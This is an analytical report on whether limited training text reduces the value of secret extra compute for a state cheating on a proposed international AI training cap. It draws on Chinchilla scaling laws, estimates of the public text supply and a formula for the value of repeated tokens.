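# How far limited training data reduces the value of covert compute under a treaty cap

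## Compute caps, training data and the question of a covert surplus

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some proposals for an international treaty on advanced AI rely on such a cap, because the most capable models have come from the largest training runs and only a few companies make the expensive chips those runs need. A state that signed the treaty could cheat by secretly training with more computation than the cap allows. Its gain would depend partly on how much good text it had, because language models learn from text and a larger run ordinarily needs more text as well as more chips. If good text is already scarce at the permitted scale, the state would have to use part of the extra computation to train on text the model has already seen, or for something else.

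### How computation and text become a model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To set them, the developer splits text into tokens, pieces of about three quarters of an English word. The computer predicts each next token, compares it with the real one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The model's loss is its average error on text held back from training, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%. Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it falls so regularly with scale that researchers can write equations for it.

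The unit of cost is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and a simple rule gives the total for a run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

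The same budget could pay for a larger model and less text, or the reverse. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind worked out the best division in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with a formula that researchers call the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test its conclusions:

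L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because language itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. Each penalty shrinks as the model or the amount of text grows, but each doubling helps less than the one before. Because the penalties add, a bigger model does not reduce the text penalty, which explains most of the difficulty a data-poor state would face.

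For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. When α and β are close to each other, the best model size and the best amount of text both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute calls for a model about ten times larger and about ten times as much text. In the experiments, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, on a similar compute budget. The rule minimises only training compute, and developers often go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

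In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data behind the law from the original paper's charts. They found that the law's published constants fitted those data poorly and were inconsistent with the 20:1 rule. Their own fit, which agrees with the rule, gives E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

### What the treaty proposals would limit

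*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most fully worked-out fixed cap. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Under the proposed agreement, no party may conduct, or allow on its territory, a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would see all the code and training data. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). This lower limit is meant to prevent large improvements to the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which cannot be recalled because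 anyone can download them.

The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and self-play. Using a finished model to generate new text seems to fall outside this definition, although the draft lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models.

Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. The cap is a little under the 3 × 10^24 FLOP they give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, and far below the largest runs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability,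 by a factor of about three a year on the estimate Scher and colleagues use. The draft therefore restricts research into such algorithms and lets the treaty's technical body change the thresholds.

Other schemes let permitted computation grow. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026 under the name Plan A, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and then develop AI slowly and in the open. Companies train in monitored data centres under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise together and at the same rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. *AI 2040* lets hardware expand and holds back algorithms, on the ground that algorithms would spread to a hidden project and chips would not. In the discussion after the announcement, one commenter preferred the opposite, with the supply of compute heavily restricted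 and algorithms still progressing but more slowly, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years.

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, have since proposed a different kind of limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). It would restrict the share of a company's computing that goes to research on more capable models. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, with about half of all computing serving customers. The rule sets no fixed number of FLOP per run, so a cheater's excess can't be measured against a permitted run.

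### How large a covert project might be

Analysts count hidden hardware in H100-equivalents, each with the processing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In a post, MIRI's governance team guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the draft treaty, but added that nobody knows.

Plan A's figures are higher. It estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese diversion effort starting a year before the deal would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without accounting for later detection. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000. Both figures are small compared with the roughly 200 million that the scenario assumes for the whole world at the start of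 2029. In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions that he posted the day after the launch, Larsen (2026) wrote that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remained substantially uncertain.

The one real case of comparable size is the smuggling of AI chips into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. The case shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can move outside official channels, but not that they could get past treaty inspectors with access to data centres.

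How much these stocks matter depends on the cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would need just over a day. The table gives the same calculation for a 100-day run.

| Hidden hardware | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
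| MIRI, low end of guess | 10,000 | 8.6 × 10^25 | about 86 |
| MIRI, high end of guess; Plan A, one branch | 500,000 | 4.3 × 10^27 | about 4,300 |
| Plan A, median before detection | 1,500,000 | 1.3 × 10^28 | about 13,000 |

These multiples are upper estimates, because few single runs on hundreds of thousands of chips would sustain half of peak speed, and a secret programme would spend much of its time on experiments and failed attempts. But even a tenth of each figure would be 9 to 1,300 times the computation of the permitted run. Under a fixed cap as low as MIRI's, a covert project of the size that analysts expect would therefore have plenty of computation, and text could plausibly be the input that runs short. By the square-root rule, a project with a 4,300-fold surplus would need about 66 times as much text as the permitted run.

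Under Plan A, by contrast, the legal projects have far more hardware than the hidden one, whose main advantage is that it can ignore the ceiling on capabilities. Astral Codex Ten, which takes the untracked share of chips to be 1.5%, cites a calculation by the Plan A team that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. A covert surplus over the permitted training run is mainly a problem for treaties with a fixed, low cap.

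Neither group treats the supply of text as a separate limit. MIRI's post on covert projects lists chips, algorithms and data as the three inputs to AI development. For simplicity, it places data under restrictions on research, because methods of selecting and generating data resemble algorithms. That is reasonable for drafting a treaty, but it leaves open what a state could do with thousands of times the permitted computation and little more text than everyone else has.

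### The question in exact form

An analyst starts with three quantities: the cap in FLOP, the number of unique tokens the cheating state can use (each counted once, however often the model sees it), and the covert surplus, which is the state's training compute as a multiple of the permitted run. The analyst then calculates the surplus in effective compute, which is the FLOP that would give the same loss if fresh text were unlimited. If a tenfold surplus lowers the loss only as far as a fourfold surplus would with ample text, its effective value is four.

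The Chinchilla scaling law can be used to estimate how much a shortage of text reduces the value of covert compute. In a deliberately harsh example, the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the state has only the 1.8 trillion tokens that a permitted run would use to train a 91-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, that run ends with a loss of about 1.960, of which 0.074 is the penalty for model size and 0.068 the penalty for limited text. Ten times the compute with ample fresh text would lower the loss to 1.912. Without more text, the state could use the whole surplus to train a model ten times larger, still passing over its text only once. The size penalty would then fall to 0.033 while the text penalty stayed at 0.068, giving a loss of 1.919. A run with ample text would reach the same loss with about 6.7 times the permitted compute, so the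 tenfold surplus keeps about two thirds of its value.

Larger surpluses lose much more of their value. A hundredfold surplus used in this way is worth about 20 times the permitted run, and no surplus could be worth more than about 60 times, because the text penalty stays constant. Even the 4,300-fold and 13,000-fold multiples in the table would be worth less than that. These estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate the scaling law to models more than 50 times larger than any in the experiments behind it and assume that oversized models keep their full value. They also leave out everything else a state might do, such as training on the same text a second time.

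To estimate effective compute, the analyst first checks whether the permitted run and the covert run would need more text than exists. If so, the analyst uses a scaling law for repeated tokens to convert extra passes over the text into an equivalent amount of fresh text, up to the point where further passes stop helping. The analyst then adds whatever the state could gain from training methods that extract more from the same text, from computer-written text, and from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This gives a range for effective compute, which the analyst can check against the record of actual frontier models.

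## Checking whether data or compute binds at the permitted scale

Few cheating states are likely to be limited to 1.8 trillion tokens, like the state in the harsh example. A cheater could go well beyond a cap of 10^24 FLOP before running short of data, since several developers have already assembled training sets about 20 times larger than a run at that cap needs. Runs of 10^27 FLOP and above come much closer to the limit of available data.

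### How many tokens a run needs

The need follows from the rule C ≈ 6ND. Let r be the number of tokens per parameter, so that the model has N = D/r parameters. Substituting gives C = 6D²/r, and solving for D gives

D = √(rC/6)

The amount of data needed therefore grows with the square root of both r and compute. The table applies the formula to three round compute budgets and to two of analysts' guesses about the size of a hidden chip stock.

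| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens at r = 20 | Tokens at r = 240 | Tokens at r = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cap | 10^24 | 1.8 trillion | 6.3 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 100 times the low cap | 10^26 | 18 trillion | 63 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents for a year | 1.3 × 10^26 | 21 trillion | 71 trillion | 205 trillion |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents for a year | 6.3 × 10^27 | 145 trillion | 502 trillion | 1,450 trillion |
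| 10,000 times the low cap | 10^28 | 183 trillion | 632 trillion | 1,830 trillion |

The two hardware rows assume that an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and that the project runs its chips at 40% of that speed on average. Vladimir Nesov (2025) uses both figures in the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*. If the larger project used 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would do 2.5 times as much computation in the year and need about 230 trillion tokens at r = 20.

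Developers sometimes train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to save on running costs. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens, where the Chinchilla law would have suggested about 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Meta therefore used nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and the run took only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the cap proposed in MIRI's draft. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier developers now train models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, which would be about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

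Sparse models also raise the ratio of tokens to parameters. In a mixture of experts, the design behind many recent large models, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. N in the formula counts only the parameters active for that token. Nesov reads a January 2025 study of sparsity as showing that a model with one eighth of its experts active needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one with a thirty-second active needs about six times as many. He applies these multipliers to a dense ratio of 40, which Meta measured on its own data at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and gets 120 to 240 tokens per active parameter. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would then need 280 to 400 trillion tokens. At 10^24 FLOP, where the older ratio of 20 is probably still about right, a run would need 3 to 4.5 trillion with the same multipliers. *Compute-Optimal Is Not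 Cluster-Optimal* (2026) supports the direction of the effect with separate experiments. At every compute budget tested, the best sparse model had fewer active parameters than the best denser one, which leaves more of the budget for tokens.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a pair of Chinese open models, shows both effects. The smaller model, Flash, has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens. That is about 2,500 tokens per active parameter and, by the 6ND rule, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger model, Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 670 tokens per active parameter and close to 10^25 FLOP.

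A developer who trains a small model for a long time is limited mostly by parameters, so these token counts alone do not show that text is scarce near the low cap. At r = 2,000 tokens per parameter, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP trains a model of 9 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the penalty for limited size is 0.165 and the penalty for limited text is only 0.029. A cheating state could train a model 100 times larger on the same 18 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, and so use 100 times as much compute without finding any more text.

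A state short of text can also choose a denser model. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared models with different numbers of experts and different numbers active per token. Performance on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per parameter, and denser models retained more of that performance when data was limited. Developers choose high ratios when they have plenty of text and many users to serve. For a covert run that aims at the most capable model, r = 20 is the better starting point, although a project that planned to run many copies would have some reason to go higher.

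### How much public text exists

The standard estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, substantially revised in 2024). They multiply the number of pages on the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines can reach, by the average amount of text per page. The page count is their estimate of the size of Google's index, 250 billion pages, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Pages in Common Crawl, an open web archive, average about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token corresponds to about four bytes. A simulation over the ranges of all these inputs gives 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

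Most of that sixteenfold range comes from the page count. Villalobos and colleagues use Google's index as a stand-in, and expect it to be within a factor of two to five of the true count. Their method also suggests that the index has hardly grown in a decade, which they find hard to believe, and they settle on growth of between 0 and 10% a year.

As a check, they estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and 3,100 trillion when past years are included. This total includes social media and other pages closed to search engines, so it's an upper bound for the indexed web and far above what most developers could collect.

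Much of the indexed web is spam, boilerplate or near-duplicate text. Villalobos and colleagues judge from experiments with filtered datasets that a developer can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly harming the model. The low end matches an experiment in which the best model was trained on a tenth of the original archive. That leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens of the central figure of 510 trillion.

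The headline number is larger because it counts repeated passes over the same text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the researchers' own summary of the 2024 revision, puts the "effective stock" at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and attributes a factor of two to five to repetition. An analyst who models repetition separately has to divide out this factor to avoid counting the benefit twice. That leaves 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens, which agrees well with the range from filtering. A central figure of 100 trillion is reasonable for general public text, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

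The estimate has changed enough to warrant caution. The 2022 version put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. It assumed that about half of good training data had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold, and the allowance for repetition raised it again. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, still puts the stock between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens. It also finds that the training sets of leading language models have grown 2.7-fold a year and that developers could plausibly exhaust general public text before 2027.

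### What developers have collected

The size of actual corpora matters too, because a state may not be able to gather and clean the whole web. The largest open corpus is DCLM-Pool, which contains the text of all Common Crawl pages from before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied the usual filters to a small random sample of it. A filter for English left 28% of the tokens. Adding rules against repetitive and badly formed pages, modeled on those of the earlier RefinedWeb corpus, left 13%. The full DCLM pipeline, which also removes duplicates and keeps only pages that a classifier scores highly, left about 2%. The published output of that pipeline, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens.

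Duplicates alone account for much of the loss. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-identical documents across all its snapshots. Selecting educational text also shrinks a corpus. According to Kube-Dojo's *The Data Exhaustion Limit*, an online history of the subject, FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl, and its educational subset contains 1.3 trillion.

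| Corpus | Larger version | After further filtering |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM, RefinedWeb-style rules | 240 trillion | about 31 trillion (13% of the pool) |
| DCLM, full pipeline | 240 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| English text in *InfoLaw* | 15 trillion | 3.7 trillion (duplicates removed) |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 1.3 trillion (educational pages) |

Companies that build large models report training on more tokens than the strictly filtered corpora contain. Nesov cites 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025. The two DeepSeek-V4 models of 2026 used 32 and 33 trillion. Smaller developers use fewer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SKT, reports 8.2 trillion.

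These counts may overstate the amount of unique human text. Ni and colleagues warn that published figures may include repeated tokens, and the A.X K2 total also contains synthetic data. Even so, the largest counts are close to the 31 trillion tokens that remain in DCLM-Pool after loose filtering. A state with a competent AI industry could probably assemble 30 to 40 trillion tokens of general text, whatever the true size of the web.

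The largest disclosed training sets did not grow between 2025 and 2026, although the trend in *AI in 2030* implied growth from 40 trillion tokens to over 100 trillion in a year. A shortage of good text could explain this, but so could a shortage of chips at the companies that publish their figures. The American companies with the most compute mostly keep their token counts secret. Patel and Han, who looked at the sources of recent progress in training, leave open whether good text is running out but say they have no particular reason to think it is.

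### Why "high-quality" data has no single size

Villalobos and colleagues admit that there is no accepted measure of data quality. They provisionally define one dataset as better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size. Under that definition, quality is a matter of degree, so a developer building a corpus has to choose a cut-off.

The count of "good" tokens depends heavily on where the quality cutoff is set. Liu and colleagues ranked their 3.7 trillion tokens by quality score. The top 5% is about 185 billion tokens, and the top 20% is about 740 billion. For a model of 2.5 billion parameters, the best mixture their method found took half its tokens from the top 5% and nearly all the rest from the next 15%. All three totals are defensible sizes for the "good" part of this corpus.

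The right quality cut-off also depends on how much compute the run uses. With little compute, a developer can train on only a fraction of the web and does best to choose the highest-quality text. With more compute, strict filtering means repeating the same documents many times, so lower-quality but fresh text becomes more attractive. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, unfiltered web text went from the worst choice to the best as compute increased, at least on a small sample. The stock of usable text therefore probably grows with the size of the run, so any fixed figure would somewhat understate the data available to a very large covert project.

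Better sorting can raise the value of text without adding any. Patel and Han trained small models on each year's best public corpus and with each year's best public training recipe from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer corpora improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute would have, while the newer recipes were equivalent to 3.7 times the compute. The gain from better corpora may be smaller for large models, which have more capacity to spare for poor text, and part of the gain came from having larger scrapes to choose from. Token counts also depend on the software used to split the text. Motif's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with another developer's software, which is enough to change an estimated compute threshold by more than 40%.

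### Which kinds of text run short first

A model needs a mixture of different kinds of text, and the scarcest kind runs out before the total supply does. Suppose one kind makes up a share s of the mixture and the developer has U_d unique tokens of it. A training run on D tokens uses sD tokens of that kind, so the developer has to repeat some of them once D exceeds U_d/s. A kind of text is scarce when developers want it to make up a larger share of the mixture than it does of the web.

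If the top 5% of the *InfoLaw* corpus makes up half the training mixture, those documents start to repeat after 370 billion total tokens, about a fifth of the 1.8 trillion that a run at 10^24 FLOP needs. Over the full run, the model would see each of them about five times. A developer who has that corpus and selects this strictly is therefore data-bound even under the low cap.

Data in code, mathematics and smaller languages runs short because developers give it extra weight and people have written much less of it. Developers favor this data because models learn skills from it that they learn poorly from ordinary web pages. Motif's developers, for example, designed their mixture to strengthen programming, mathematics and Korean, and enlarged it from 19 datasets to 57 during training. *AI in 2030* notes that models perform worse in some programming languages than in others, presumably because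 less public code exists in them.

The DCLM figures give a rough idea of how scarce text is in languages other than English. The English filter keeps 28% of the data, and the remaining 72% contains every other language as well as pages that failed the filter for other reasons. SKT's methods suggest how a developer responds when text in its own language is scarce. The company built a system to recover text from PDF files, which included a vision model specialised in Korean. It also generated synthetic text and gave some kinds of text more than their natural share of the training data.

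How much limited data constrains a cheating state depends on what kind of model it wants. A general model can learn most of its knowledge from English text, so a state with little text in its own language loses little if it is willing to train on English. A state that wants a model with exceptional ability in programming or mathematics will run short of data sooner. But computers can often check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to generate more training data.

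### Where the crossover lies

The token formula also runs in reverse. With U unique tokens, the largest run that needs no repetition is

C* = 6U²/r

A run is compute-bound below C*, because it could still use more FLOP to train on fresh text, and data-bound above it. The table gives C* for four possible data supplies, treating all of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens as unique.

| Unique tokens available | C* at r = 20 | C* at r = 240 | C* at r = 2,000 |
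|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 trillion (DCLM-Baseline) | 4.3 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| 33 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 100 trillion (central estimate) | 3.0 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 200 trillion (upper end after filtering) | 1.2 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the supply of general text does not limit the permitted run at r = 20, and there is enough fresh text for a small surplus too. DCLM-Baseline is large enough for a surplus of about four, a training set like DeepSeek's for about 330, and 100 trillion tokens for about 3,000. A covert project with 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore train for a year, at about 130 times the cap, on no more text than several companies have already gathered. The supply looks doubtful only at the top of the range that MIRI's team guessed. A project with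 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 145 trillion tokens in a year, which is more than the central estimate of the stock but still within the estimate's range.

The margin shrinks quickly if the treaty allows larger runs. At a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the permitted run needs 18 trillion tokens and a tenfold surplus needs 58 trillion, which is more than any of the models above used. With 33 trillion tokens, the state would begin to repeat text at a surplus of just over threefold, and with 100 trillion, at about thirtyfold. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI put the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs 41 trillion tokens, almost exactly the size of the largest disclosed training set.

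At a cap of 10^28 FLOP, a permitted run would need 183 trillion tokens. Unless the stock of text is near the top of its range, honest developers would already be repeating text, and a cheater would have hardly any fresh text for its extra compute. Data scarcity would then reduce the value of cheating from the first extra FLOP, but only if the treaty permitted runs about 20 times larger than the largest known run.

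Errors in the supply estimate matter most, because U is squared in the formula. The 95% range for the indexed web spans a factor of 16 in tokens, or about 260 in compute. The range for the usable share, from 10% to 40%, adds another factor of 16 in compute. Changing r from 20 to 2,000 lowers the crossover a hundredfold. Choosing a diffusion language model lowers it by a factor of 4 to 25, since Ni and colleagues found that these models need two to five times as much data at the same compute. Errors about the hidden hardware matter less, because a covert project with twice as many chips as the analyst believes needs only 41% more text.

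The crossover also changes over time. If the web grew by 10% a year, the top of the range given by Villalobos and colleagues, the stock would grow 2.6-fold in ten years and the crossover nearly sevenfold, provided that the new pages were as useful as the old. A treaty meant to last for decades therefore could not rely on today's figures.

The crossover is also a soft limit, because a state can still benefit from more compute beyond it. It can keep the text fixed and make the model larger, which can use up to about a hundred times more compute before the gains level off, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's summary. It can also train on the same text again, and a second pass helps nearly as much as fresh data.

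## Pricing repeated tokens with the effective-data law

To estimate the value of further passes over the same text, an analyst needs to convert repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) supplied the conversion that most later work either uses or disputes. It enters a repeated dataset into the Chinchilla law as its effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), for example, uses this framework to compare diffusion and autoregressive language models.

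### The experiments

The team trained more than 400 models, from about 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. The text came from C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. Each run repeated its whole dataset, reshuffled on every pass. The smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones, so differences in content could not explain much of the difference in loss. The team measured loss on held-out text, because a model that sees the same pages many times gets better at predicting those pages even after it has stopped learning anything general.

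In one group of runs, the researchers fixed the number of unique tokens at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion and varied the model size and the number of epochs. In another, they fixed the compute by training models of 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters on totals of 55, 84 and 178 billion tokens, respectively. They then cut the number of unique tokens step by step, which raised the number of epochs from one to 44. The largest compute budget was 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of a 10^24 FLOP cap. They repeated the fixed-compute runs on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, and saw the same pattern.

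### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from one assumption: each pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. Let U be the number of unique tokens, R the number of repeats (epochs minus one) and δ the fraction of value lost at each repeat. The effective data D′ is then a geometric series:

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

The series sums to

D′ = U + U · [(1 − δ)/δ] · [1 − (1 − δ)^R]

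Muennighoff and colleagues write R* for (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, (1 − δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*), which gives the formula in its usual form:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

For a few repeats, the bracket is close to R/R*, so D′ is close to U(1 + R) and repeated tokens are worth almost as much as fresh ones. As R grows, the exponential term vanishes and D′ levels off at U(1 + R*). The approximation loses little accuracy. In the paper's example, where each repeat keeps 75% of the value of the last, five epochs are worth 3.05 fresh ones by the exact sum and 3.21 by the formula.

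The experiments gave R* = 15.388, which means that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. (A token keeps a share 1 − 1/R* of its value with each repeat, though the paper's main text describes this as the share it loses.) After R* repeats, another pass is worth 37% of a fresh one, and the repeated tokens so far have been worth 63% on average, so the paper is using the term loosely when it calls R* roughly a "half-life".

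### What each epoch is worth

The table works out the formula for datasets of any size, since only the number of epochs matters.

| Epochs | Worth in all, in fresh epochs | Worth of the last epoch | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 14.3 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 16.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
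| No limit | 16.4 | 0 | 0 |

Four epochs are therefore worth about 3.7 fresh ones. The next twelve together add less than seven, and no number of epochs is worth more than about 16. The formula gives a critical epoch count, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average, of about 25. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured these values directly on small models. It found that the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, in line with the formula, but that the critical epoch count was much lower.

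A state with a modern corpus gains a lot from training for a few epochs. Four passes over 33 trillion tokens, the size of DeepSeek's training set, are worth 123 trillion fresh tokens, more than the central estimate of all usable public text. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, a four-pass run can also use 16 times as much compute as a single pass. The state can therefore use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, rather than about 3 × 10^26, before repetition holds it back much. However, this estimate extrapolates far beyond the fixed-compute experiments, whose largest set of unique tokens was 178 billion, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek's.

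### The matching formula for oversized models

Extra compute can also go into a larger model, and the original Chinchilla law has an odd consequence here. Going from one billion parameters to ten billion lowers the loss by the same amount whether the training set is a billion tokens or a single token. Muennighoff and colleagues considered this implausible, since the additional parameters could learn nothing from one token that the first billion had not. They therefore applied the same kind of decay to model size:

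N′ = U_N + U_N · R_N* · (1 − e^(−R_N/R_N*))

U_N is the best model size for a single pass over U tokens. With the paper's constants, it is 0.051 parameters per token, or about 20 tokens per parameter. R_N is N/U_N − 1, the amount by which the model exceeds that size, as a multiple of U_N. For a model smaller than U_N, N′ equals N.

The fitted constant is R_N* = 5.310, so excess parameters lose value about three times as fast as repeated tokens. A model four times the best size counts as one 3.3 times that size, and a model ten times the best size counts as one 5.3 times that size. No model can count as more than 6.3 times the best size. The harsh example at the start assumed that the extra parameters of a tenfold larger model kept their full value, but under this formula they would lose some of it.

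The complete law puts both effective quantities into the Chinchilla equation:

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1,488/D′^0.353

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the five constants of the base law to 54 data points on C4 from the Chinchilla study, then held them fixed while estimating R* and R_N* from 182 of their own runs. These base constants differ from those of Besiroglu and colleagues because the training text differs. An analyst who combines R* with another base law is mixing estimates that were never fitted together.

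### Comparing the law with measured results

In the best-known check, from the fixed-compute runs, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. The complete law gives a difference of about 0.7%, most of it because the model is oversized for 44 billion tokens.

A half-percent increase in loss is more significant than it sounds, because about 1.87 of the model's loss of roughly 2.2 is irreducible. Based on the part that compute can reduce, the four-epoch run did as well as a run on fresh data with about a sixth less compute. The penalty is still small, given that the run needed only a quarter of the text.

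The researchers also tested the models on 19 language tasks. The table gives average scores, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

| Parameters | 1 epoch | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 14.1 |
| 4.2 billion | 22.1 | 22.3 | 22.8 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 15.2 |
| 8.7 billion | 26.2 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 18.3 |

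Up to four epochs, the differences are within the noise. The scores then fall, and by 44 epochs they are roughly a third lower. The scores for the two smaller sizes are averages over five training runs, but each score for the largest comes from a single run, so the fall from 26.8 to 23.5 between four and seven epochs may be partly chance.

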